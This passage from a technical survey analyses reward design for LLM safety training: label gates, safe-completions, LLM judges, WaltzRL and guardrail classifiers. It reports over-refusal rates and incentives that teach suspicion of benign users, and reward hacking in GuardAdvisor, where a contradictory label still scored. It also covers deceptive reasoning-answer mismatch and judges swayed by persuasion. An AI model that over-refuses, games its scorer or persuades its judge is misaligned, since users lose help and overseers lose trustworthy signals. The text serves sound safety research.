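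*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide whether to look up safety rules before answering. A tool gives it access to 107 rules in 21 categories. The reward penalizes faulty or invented tool calls, but the main scores depend on the prompt's label.

| Prompt's label | Helping | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
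| Benign but sensitive | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 0 | 1.5 |

If the agent assigns probability p to the prompt being benign, helping earns 1.5p on average. Refusing earns 0.5p + 1.5(1 − p), which simplifies to 1.5 − p. Helping is therefore better only when p is above 0.6, which looks like a modest preference for caution.

The full training formula removes this preference. It multiplies the GRPO advantage, which is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, by a weight w_i. Suppose the model samples eight replies, four that help and four that refuse. Under a benign label, the average reward is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so helping gets +1 and refusing gets −1 before weighting. Under a harmful label, the average and standard deviation are both 0.75, so helping gets −1 and refusing gets +1. The two updates are the same size, although under the stated scores a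 mistake on a harmful prompt loses 1.5 times as much reward as one on a benign prompt. The weight does not restore this difference, because it depends on how many sampled replies used the tool, not on the label. For messages that could carry either label, the threshold between helping and refusing is therefore about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a larger model's use of the tool, then applied reinforcement learning with this reward. Imitation raised the average share of safe replies on five benchmarks from 68.90% to 97.20%, but also raised over-refusal from 5.07% to 14.98%. Reinforcement learning then lowered over-refusal to 4.33% and raised safety slightly, to 98.98%.

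The final over-refusal figure is less impressive than it looks. It is lower than the original model's average only because over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 15.09% to 5.23%, and the benign training prompts came from OR-Bench. On each of the other four tests, the trained model refused more often than the original, for example 5.60% against 3.20% on XSTest. These increases are small for such a large gain in safety, but the classifier that scored safety and refusals in training also judged the final tests, so its mistakes could have inflated the results.

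Two later gates also score the model's written reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, wanted to stop models from reasoning their way towards harmful help and then giving a safe answer, or the reverse. For harmful prompts, their method, SARA, uses the reward

R = ½ · R_cot · R_SA + ½ · R_ans

R_cot measures the safety of the reasoning, and R_ans measures the safety of the answer. R_SA measures how early the model recognises harmful intent and responds by refusing, stopping or redirecting. It is 1 if this happens in the first sentence, falls steadily the later it happens, and is 0 if it never does. For benign prompts, an LLM judge scores only how far the answer avoids refusing.

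This makes wrong labels more harmful. If a benign prompt is labeled harmful, a safe and helpful answer whose reasoning identifies no harmful intent earns only ½, while a refusal that identifies such intent in its first sentence earns 1. The agent therefore learns to suspect people who have done nothing suspicious. If a harmful prompt is labeled benign, the benign branch has no safety score to catch a harmful answer.

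Zhou and colleagues used SARA to train models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of safe answers to one set of harmful prompts rose from 79.8% to 95.4%, and its helpfulness score on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 67.55 to 91.21. Their 14-billion-parameter model's score on the same helpfulness test fell from 97.80 to 96.82, so SARA reduced over-refusal only in the model that often over-refused before training.

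They also trained the smaller model on R_SA alone. When an attacker forced the start of its reasoning, the model recognised and acted on the harmful intent in 71.6% of its reasoning traces, compared with 57.8% when only the final answer earned reward. But only 93.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.4% under the answer-only reward. Recognising an adversary earlier does not ensure a safe answer, so the answer needs its own reward.

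*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the label to change what counts as good reasoning. For a harmful prompt, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the whole output is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe and useful advice. For a benign prompt, the reasoning should conclude that the request is harmless, and the answer should agree with the reasoning and be correct and helpful. Another model writes guidelines for each prompt on what GPT-4o should look for.

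When a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters was trained without the benign rewards, 98.99% of its replies were safe, but it refused 47.67% of benign prompts. Adding the benign rewards and prompts cut false refusals to 22.33% and lowered safety to 96.05%. This is a good tradeoff, but false refusals were still almost five times as common as the original model's 4.67%, even with rewards for helping in both the reasoning and the answer.

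Sun and colleagues also report an average safety score of 92.80 for this model before the benign rewards, compared with 73.04 for one trained with TARS. These scores don't show which gate handles unknown partners better, because the average includes tests of whether the reasoning identifies risks, which their reward trains directly, and their over-refusal comparison leaves out TARS.

| Gate | Source of the label | What counts with a harmful label | What counts with a benign label |
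|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | Simulated partner's type | Safety of the reply | Safety and fulfilment of the request |
| TARS | Dataset tag | Safety of the answer | Task completion |
| Wang and colleagues | Dataset tag | Safety of the answer | Safety and compliance |
| SARA | Dataset tag | Safety of reasoning and answer, early recognition of harm | Not refusing |
| SAVeR² | Dataset tag | Risk assessment, safety, consistency, safe advice | Finding no harm, consistency, useful answer |

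### The share of adversaries in training

A gated agent learns how common adversaries are as well as how they write. Adversarial partners might be ten times as likely as benign ones to give a certain cue, such as a request to leave out the safety warnings. If half the training partners are adversarial, the odds that a partner is benign start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 10 after the cue, so p is about 9%. If only 1% are adversarial, the odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to 9.9 to 1, so p is about 91%. The cue is equally informative in both cases, but an agent with a threshold of 50% should refuse in the first and help in the second.

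An agent trained on the balanced mix might meet 10,000 real partners, of whom 100 are adversarial. If half of the adversaries and 5% of the benign partners give the cue, the agent will refuse 50 adversaries and 495 benign partners, so about 91% of its refusals will be mistakes.

Those mistakes may still be worthwhile if harmful compliance is bad enough. A developer who considers it 20 times as bad as over-refusal should want the agent to refuse when the probability that its partner is benign is below about 95%, which includes the 91% case. But training on equal numbers of benign and adversarial partners with equal penalties goes much further. It produces the same decisions as training on 1% adversaries with harmful compliance counting 99 times as much as over-refusal. A developer who balances the dataset for convenience may not have intended that ratio.

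The mix of harmful and harmless prompts is especially important for methods such as TARS that normalise the rewards separately for each prompt, because the size of the penalty then cancels out. With 10% harmful prompts, refusing becomes the better choice only when a message is more than nine times as likely to appear in the harmful set as in the harmless set. With 90%, anything above one-ninth as likely is enough. Kim and colleagues found that a larger harmful share leads to more refusals, which fits this calculation, but they did not measure the model's beliefs.

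Developers can correct for the mix by giving benign examples more weight, or by changing the penalty if their training method preserves it. Both corrections require an estimate of how many real partners are adversarial, which is hard to get because successful adversaries look benign. Testing on realistic traffic at least shows how a model performs with the partners it will meet. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent use of GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI cautions that estimates made this way are imperfect, partly because traffic changes.

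### Scoring the answer without a label

Yuan and colleagues object that a correct label may be impossible to infer from the prompt. A reward that teaches the model either to comply fully or to refuse then forces it to guess on dual-use requests. Refusing fails students and professionals, while complying may give dangerous detail to someone whose question sounds harmless. Safe-completions are meant to remove the need to guess.

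In the first stage of training, a reasoning model is given the relevant policy and writes example replies, and the new model learns to imitate the reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, general guidance on restricted topics, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the product of the helpfulness and safety scores as the reward.

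OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A broad overview of how criminals operate can pass this test, but a practical guide would not.

In principle, an output-centric reward removes the problem of the training mix, because p doesn't affect which reply scores best. But it also limits what a benign expert can get, since the reply has to be safe enough to give to anyone who might send that message.

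Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training taught refusals or safe-completions. The second pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Those two also differ in many other ways, so only the first pair isolates the effect of the training method.

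The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model marked each reply as safe or unsafe, rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4, and judged the intent from the prompt alone.

| Intent class | Safe-completions compared with refusals, matched pair | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
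|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 percentage points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, more helpful by over 1 point | 10 percentage points safer, more helpful |

The dual-use row is the best evidence for the method, because the matched models show that the change in training improved safety where intent was unclear. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is weaker evidence, because a model trained to add advice and alternatives to its refusals will score higher even if the person asking has no use for the additions. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and a suitable alternative can score 3.

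Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the matched models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among unsafe replies to these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's and 42.7% of o3's posed a moderate or high risk of harm. But on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the matched safe-completion model was unsafe slightly more often than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues suggest these extra failures were probably less severe.

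Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grades. Three to five people compared the replies to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers' agreement matters because the training rewarded compliance with OpenAI's policy, so graders using that policy could have favoured the safe-completion model for following it.

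OpenAI's more recent evaluations also focus on the output. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI says the main measure on its difficult safety tests is whether the model avoids producing content that its policies disallow. A refusal passes even if the user's request was legitimate, and a developer could apply the same measure to a model trained with a gate, so the measure is weak evidence about how OpenAI trains its models. Uppaal and colleagues say directly that GPT-5.4 received safe-completion training.

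### Where output scoring falls short

Under OpenAI's policy, the model refuses users who announce a harmful purpose, even when they ask for general information that the policy would otherwise allow. But an adversary who doesn't state that purpose gets the same answer as everyone else, so the method relies on that answer being safe.

Scorers can also misjudge answers when hidden intent is not an issue. One of GPT-5.5's safety scores was worse than it should have been because it counted translations of disallowed content that users had supplied as violations. OpenAI investigated and found that these translations did not violate its policies. In training, an error like this would penalise the model for legitimate translation.

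A more fundamental problem is that general, non-operational information, which Yuan and colleagues treat as a safe middle ground between full compliance and refusal, can be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal and colleagues sorted 20 models' replies to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. On average across models, 58.14% of high-level answers on the requested topic were unsafe, compared with 52.06% of direct answers. An explanation with no instructions can still reveal how a harmful method works or where a system is weak. When a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 18.65% of its answers were unsafe.

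The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of unsafe. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's policy, which allows many high-level answers, while Uppaal and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the severity of harm. The models also chose when to reframe a request, and may have done so more often when a safer task was easy to find. The figures are still a good reason not to reward vagueness as if it were safety, though they do not prove that reframing would make every answer safer.

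The benchmark also has a stricter test, which a model passes only if its answers to the benign, dual-use and malicious versions of a task are all safe. All the models did worse on this test than on average safety. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent across versions. GPT-5.4 also had the highest average utility, 0.56 out of 1, where utility is helpfulness multiplied by a safety score of 0 or 1. The average for all models was 0.42.

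This is mildly encouraging for safe-completions, but GPT-5.4 differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the training method. Uppaal and colleagues did not test matched models, one trained with a gate and the other with an output-centric reward, so their results show that inconsistency is widespread but not which reward would reduce it most.

### Verification in place of inference

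Neither kind of reward lets an agent tell apart partners who send identical messages. Verified access, as in OpenAI's 2026 scheme for security professionals, can help, and a worked example shows how much.

Suppose 1% of applicants are adversarial, and the check passes 95% of benign applicants and 10% of adversarial ones. Among those who pass, the odds of being benign rise from 99:1 to about 940:1. The suspicious cue from the earlier example then lowers p to about 99%, compared with 91% for someone who has not passed a check. If harmful compliance is 20 times as bad as over-refusal, the agent should help only when p is above about 95%, so it should help the verified user and refuse the unverified one.

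The agent can be shown a partner's verified status during training because, unlike a training label, the status will still be available after release. The agent can then learn to give verified partners fuller answers. Verified status does not prove that a request is legitimate, since a verified professional can misuse their access or lose control of their account. People with legitimate needs who cannot or will not verify their identity still depend on the agent's judgement of what they write.

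## LLM judges as scorers of helpfulness and refusal

The thresholds worked out so far assume that the scores are correct. In practice, a language model often assigns them, and the agent learns from incorrect scores as readily as from correct ones.

### One judging call

In a judging call, a program fills a template with the material to be scored, sends it to the judge and reads a verdict from the judge's output. The template contains the reply and usually the request. In a conversation it also needs the earlier turns, because the judge cannot assess a reply such as "yes, and the same steps work on the newer model" without them.

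The partner's type can enter the scoring either during the judge's evaluation or afterwards. Belaire and colleagues use an LLM judge for a helpfulness score that already depends on the type. Zhang and colleagues add the type afterwards. Their judge is WildGuard, an open model trained to label prompts and replies, and they use two of its labels: whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A program then counts a refusal as an over-refusal if the prompt came from OR-Bench. The over-refusal label therefore depends on OR-Bench having sorted its prompts correctly, however accurate WildGuard is.

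The rubric is the part of the template that defines what to look for. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for the second model in their system, which critiques replies. Their rubric forbids content that encourages, enables or excuses harm, and lists 14 prohibited categories. It allows analysis, history, criticism and news reporting on any subject, as long as the reply does not promote or facilitate harm. The model writes out its reasoning, then marks as true or false whether the reply is unsafe and whether it over-refuses.

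Finally, the program turns the verdict into a number. In the reward for the conversation agent, two answers of "false" become 1 and anything else becomes 0. The program also needs a rule for verdicts it cannot read. Xinran Zhang (2026) found in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that 4.6% of the judge's outputs were unreadable. If those count as 0, the agent loses reward for replies that lead to unreadable verdicts.

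### Binary, graded and pairwise verdicts

A binary verdict is the easiest to convert into a reward, but it gives a nearly acceptable response the same score as a complete failure. A graded verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5, gives partial credit, though the developer has to trust that a 4 means the same thing from one prompt to the next.

Using a graded scale instead of a binary one does not reliably make a judge less likely to change its verdict when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta researchers had nine models judge the same items on both scales and then challenged the verdicts. On one safety dataset, expressing mild doubt changed 28.0% of binary verdicts and 11.9% of graded ones. Falsely claiming that three reviewers disagreed changed 29.0% of binary verdicts and 39.5% of graded ones, even though a graded verdict generally had to move by at least two points to count as changed.

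A pairwise judge picks the better of two replies. A widely used prompt for such judges, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, appears in *EnGRICH* (2026). It tells the judge to write its own answer first, then compare both replies with it and correct their mistakes. It also tells the judge that when a user's request is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more helpful than answering on an assumption, so a reply that asks a clarifying question can win.

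Developers often convert pairwise verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A wins three comparisons out of four, its score r_A is about 1.1 higher than r_B. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the formula's prediction, so the scores show which reply is better but not whether either is safe enough to send, and one reply still wins when both give harmful help. A developer who wants to combine pairwise helpfulness scores with a safety score therefore has to choose a zero point and a scale.

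### Why refusal and helpfulness need separate questions

If an LLM judge is asked only whether a reply is helpful, it may mark down a correct refusal to an adversarial partner and reward detailed help with a harmful request. Asking only whether the reply is a refusal misses answers that appear to comply but give the user nothing useful.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows the second problem. A user asked for the advantages of downplaying the significance of environmental conservation, and the agent refused. After feedback, it wrote several paragraphs on the arguments for and against conservation, without explaining what anyone gains by downplaying it. Zhang and colleagues present this as an over-refusal successfully converted to compliance. The new reply meets the conditions for full reward because it is neither unsafe nor a refusal, even though it does not answer the question.

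A refusal that points the user to a lawful way of getting what they need is more useful than a bare refusal, and it earns credit on OpenAI's helpfulness scale. The judge should therefore answer one question about whether the reply declined the request and another about how well it served the user's legitimate need. The first answer becomes an over-refusal label once the partner's type is known.

### WaltzRL, a judge and a second agent

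WaltzRL, which Zhang and colleagues from Meta and Johns Hopkins University presented at ICLR 2026, has two agents that both start as Llama 3.1 8B. The conversation agent writes a reply, and the feedback agent labels it as unsafe, over-refusing or neither. If it finds a fault, the feedback agent sends advice and the conversation agent writes a new reply. The conversation agent sees the advice but not the labels or the reasoning behind them. Training used 10,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless ones from OR-Bench.

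The conversation agent earns the 0-or-1 reward described above. The feedback agent earns

R_f = α · R_DIR · R_label + λ · R_label + γ · R_format

R_DIR is the change in the conversation agent's reward from the first reply to the revised one, so it is 1, 0 or −1. It is also 0 if the feedback agent sends no advice. R_label is 1 if both of the feedback agent's labels match the judge's, and R_format is 1 if its output is readable. The weights are α = 0.65, λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.1.

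Zhang and colleagues compared this formula with two reduced versions. One drops the separate label reward, λ · R_label. The other also drops the requirement that the labels be right before an improvement counts. The table shows the reward the feedback agent would receive under each, with the same weights.

| First reply | What the feedback agent does | Full formula | No separate label reward | No label terms |
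|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Labels it correctly, and the advice fixes it | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Faulty | Names the wrong fault, but the advice fixes it | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Faulty | Labels it correctly, but the advice fails | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Leaves it alone | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Flags it, and the advice spoils it | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.55 |

The last column shows why removing the condition lowered label accuracy. Without it, an agent that calls an over-refusal unsafe earns as much reward as one that labels it correctly, provided the advice works. The labels then affect the reward only because a flag triggers the advice, so training gives the agent no incentive to keep them accurate. In the experiment, accuracy was highest with the full formula and lowest with no label terms. All three versions improved more replies than they made worse, though the full formula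 did slightly worse than the other two.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first trained the feedback agent alone with the full formula. They then trained both agents without the separate label reward, because good replies had become so common that this reward might have taught the feedback agent to approve everything.

In the second stage, however, the feedback agent earns 0.10 on a good reply whatever it does. It can spoil a good reply only by flagging it wrongly, and the wrong label cancels the penalty. This may be why advice on OR-Bench became more frequent during this stage, rising from 29.9% of prompts to 43.1%, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. At the end of training, the feedback agent's labels matched the judge's on 70.1% of WildJailbreak prompts but only 60.6% of OR-Bench prompts. It intervened on 6.7% of prompts in AlpacaEval, a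 set of ordinary requests, compared with 42.6% for an untrained feedback agent.

| System | Unsafe replies on WildJailbreak | Over-refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| The same agent with Llama Guard 4 blocking its output | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| Both agents, untrained | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Untrained conversation agent, template feedback from true labels | 10.6% | 28.2% |
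| Untrained conversation agent, trained feedback agent | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

WaltzRL has the lowest rate in both columns. But training the conversation agent alone with the same reward lowered over-refusal to 11.9%, so most of the drop in over-refusal came from the reward rather than the second agent. The second agent made more difference to safety, cutting unsafe replies from 13.2% to 4.6%. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 68.0% to 68.1%, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 34.8% to 33.8%.

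The template baseline tested whether the feedback agent needs to explain its feedback. Zhang and colleagues turned the true labels for each first reply into a stock sentence telling the conversation agent to avoid unsafe content or to avoid over-refusing. The baseline did much worse than WaltzRL, especially on over-refusal. They conclude that a model needs reasons before it will answer a request that looks risky.

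The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because WaltzRL's conversation agent was trained and the one receiving the templates was not. When the conversation agent was untrained in both cases, the learned feedback did slightly worse than the templates, with 11.7% unsafe replies against 10.6% and 35.1% over-refusals against 28.2%. The results from the two untrained agents are better evidence for detailed advice, because they reached 18.3% over-refusals without access to the true labels, although they left more replies unsafe.

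### How far the verdicts can be trusted

WildGuard scored the replies both in training and in the final tests, so the results would not reveal any WildGuard mistake that the agents had learned to exploit. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested WildGuard and three other safety judges against the majority verdict of three people on 100 replies, half of them harmful. WildGuard did best, missing 2% of the harmful replies and flagging 12% of the safe ones.

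Another model then rewrote the replies in different styles. A human annotator gave the rewritten replies almost the same labels as before, but the judges did not. When the replies read like stories, WildGuard missed six of the 50 harmful ones (12%) instead of one (2%). The judge built for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, missed 36% instead of 12%. Rewriting the replies as bullet points raised every judge's accuracy by one or two percentage points. Converting replies to lists before judging might therefore help a little, but such a small gain is weak evidence.

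Errors of this size barely move the threshold for helping. With WaltzRL's reward, and assuming the judge always recognises refusals, the threshold is 0.53 at WildGuard's original error rates and 0.48 at its error rates on stories. Sampling many replies poses a larger risk. If a judge has a 2% chance of missing each harmful reply, independently of the others, it has a 15% chance of missing at least one in eight. If the miss rate is 12%, that chance rises to 64%. A harmful reply that the judge misses earns as much as a refusal, so training does not discourage it.

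Judges can also favour a refusal for its style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that superficial features of a reply, above all apologetic language, could flip judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. That figure is a worst case, but it is troubling here because refusals often contain apologies. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* proposes using a rubric with explicitly defined criteria instead of one overall verdict on safety.

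The correction for length is better tested. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, and a version of that rate adjusted for length. WaltzRL's win rate rose from 26.0% to 35.3% with the adjustment, which suggests that the judge had marked its replies down partly for being short. An agent trained on the unadjusted preference could increase its reward just by writing longer replies.

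The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Xinran Zhang wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same replies from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from the phrasing, and less from whether the prompt asked for a claim-by-claim assessment or gave the judge an expert persona.

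The problem was concentrated in copyright, where verdicts varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. The judge was fairly consistent on the requests that make an adversarial partner most dangerous. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, though, and the study had no human labels to show which prompt was right. Xinran Zhang suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings, and leaves open whether combining prompts would reduce the noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work that turns rubrics into fixed, executable specifications.

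Rewriting the rubric may not change the standard an LLM judge applies. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests whether a judge told that alcohol is now unsafe will mark a prompt about wine as unsafe. It finds that judges mostly keep to their own standard of safety, even when instructed otherwise. This is a serious problem for an output-centric reward, which depends on the scorer applying the developer's policy.

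*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges did poorly on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better on explicit harms such as violence. WaltzRL's rubric prohibits professional financial, medical and legal advice, areas where a benign partner is especially likely to want a real answer.

Human labels also depend on how strictly the labelling standard is applied. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* describes a dataset of 1,476 records of agents at work, each with a strict and a lenient human label, and a judge can agree with one and not the other. On more subjective qualities, even a strong judge may agree only loosely with people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trains models to imitate human conversation, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated at 0.34 with human ratings of intentionality and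 0.35 with ratings of style. The comparison used only 50 samples and did not concern safety, so it is weak evidence of how well judges recognise a plain refusal.

*Jagged Judges* also measured how often a judge changes its verdict. Repeating a question, adding irrelevant text or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Repeated scripted objections changed 25% to 71%, and another model arguing adaptively changed 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, the changes nearly always made the verdicts less accurate overall. The researchers deliberately chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so these rates would be lower on ordinary material.

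During training, a judge normally gives each verdict once and is not challenged on it, so the lowest range is the most relevant. If a judge gave the wrong binary verdict at random 9% of the time, the average difference in reward between a good and a bad reply would shrink from 1 to 0.82. Training would be slower but still favour the good reply. Random errors average out over many samples, but a consistent preference for apologies or long answers does not. The high rates matter more when the agent can use its output to persuade the judge.

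Among warning signs that take little compute, the Meta researchers found that disagreement within a jury of several judge models worked best. When the initial majority was narrow, the verdict was more likely to change under pressure. A developer could leave such items out of training or send them to a person, though this takes several judging calls instead of one. A unanimous jury can still be wrong if its members share a bias.

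### Models that learn to please the scorer

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking in the training of GuardAdvisor, a model that labels a user's request harmful or harmless and explains why. GuardAdvisor adds its explanation to the prompt for the main model to consider when answering, rather than blocking the request as a filter would.

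The first reward checked the output for matching keywords, and it rose to nearly 1.0 within six training steps. One output labeled a request harmless, then explained that it was harmful because the user was looking for places that skip legally required age checks for alcohol. The reward did not penalize this contradiction because the label contained the expected words.

Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword match with an LLM judge that compares the model's output with a reference answer. The judge returns 1 only if the output contains exactly one valid label, the label matches the reference, and the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference's reasoning. The judge caught the contradictory output, and the new reward did not rise sharply in the same six steps. This shows that the new reward is stricter, but they did not report the accuracy of a model fully trained on the keyword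 reward for comparison.

Even with the stricter judge, training failed in a different way when the harmless requests in reinforcement learning resembled those from the earlier training stage. The model earned almost perfect rewards but became less accurate on harmless requests in testing. To address this, Huang and colleagues added harmless datasets that the model had not seen before.

| Training | Accuracy on harmless requests | Accuracy on harmful requests |
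|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68.99% | 97.78% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new dataset | 75.24% | 95.95% |
| With seven new datasets | 87.53% | 84.28% |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.08% | 85.95% |

The final model makes far fewer false accusations, but its error rate on harmful requests is 14.05%, compared with 2.22% after imitation alone. An LLM judge also scored these tests, using a rubric much like the one used for the reward. Huang and colleagues say that their approach reduces over-refusal, but they measured the main model's answers only on noisy prompts and on honesty about its limits. For sensitive requests, they give two worked examples.

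An LLM judge makes reward hacking harder but does not rule it out. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* documents reward hacking in models trained against an LLM judge. Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive to run throughout training, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model whose scores were similar. Similar scores on a sample of existing dialogues do not guarantee that the cheaper judge will stay accurate once a policy is trained to raise the scores it gives.

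## Guardrail classifiers as the harmlessness reward

A guardrail classifier has its safety policy trained into it, whereas a prompted judge applies whatever rubric the developer writes. The classifier is usually small enough to score every reply sampled during the agent's training with little compute. Several of the methods described so far use one to decide whether a reply is harmless, so its mistakes become part of the reward.

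### What a classifier reads and returns

Most guardrail classifiers are language models. They take a prompt, or a prompt and the reply to it, and write a short verdict in a fixed format. In an example on the model card for Qwen's classifier, Qwen3Guard, the verdict has two lines, "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent". When it classifies a reply, Qwen3Guard adds a line stating whether the reply is a refusal.

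The program can convert the label into a 0 or a 1, or use the classifier's confidence. WildGuard writes "yes" or "no" after the words "Harmful response:", and the probabilities of those two tokens give a score between 0 and 1. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used that score as a training reward.

Four families of classifier come up repeatedly in this research: Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team. The table gives their average F1 scores on English datasets, from the Qwen team's comparison in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 100.

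| Classifier | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 70.4 | 62.2 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 90.0 | 83.9 |

### Filtering a model and training one

Developers built these classifiers mainly as filters for released models. A filter leaves the model unchanged, and a false alarm blocks one answer to one user. But a filter can only replace answers with refusals, so it can increase over-refusal but not reduce it. This is why adding Llama Guard 4 to Zhang and colleagues' trained conversation agent raised its over-refusal.

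A filter also has to be fast. Qwen3Guard's second version, Stream, labels each token as the model writes it, so a program can stop a reply partway through. People marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 replies, and Stream's first flag fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time.

A classifier used as a reward scores complete replies during training and is not needed after release. Its errors then affect more than the replies it misjudges. A false alarm makes the policy less likely to write similar answers, so the model may stop giving useful answers that no filter would have blocked. A missed harmful reply makes similar ones more likely. Training can also exploit the classifier's gaps without an attacker searching for them, because the policy samples thousands of replies and the updates reinforce whichever ones pass. If the developer then filters the finished model's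 replies with the same classifier, it will miss the same harmful ones.

### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose safety policy applies. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

The Qwen team based the controversial label on its finding that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a classifier more permissive, changing some borderline verdicts from unsafe to safe. The team split its data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the two disagreed were labelled controversial. (The report describes the classifier with extra safe examples as the stricter one, which contradicts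 the earlier finding and is probably a slip.) The label therefore marks items whose verdict changes with the training mix, rather than disagreement between people.

The two modes show how much public datasets differ in what they count as unsafe. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

| Dataset | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
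| ToxicChat (prompts) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| XSTest (replies) | 92.1 | 93.7 |

No single boundary suits both Aegis and OpenAI Moderation. WildGuard, which has only one mode, scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, where it flags too much. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard trained without the third label scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation. When it was trained with that label, the better mode for each benchmark scored 90.9 and 80.2.

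Qwen3Guard's averages in the earlier table use whichever mode did better on each dataset, but a developer with unlabelled traffic cannot tell which mode that is. With one mode used throughout, its average on prompts would be about 86 instead of 90.0, slightly below the 87.0 of another classifier, PolyGuard. On replies, strict mode alone averages 83.6, still the best result.

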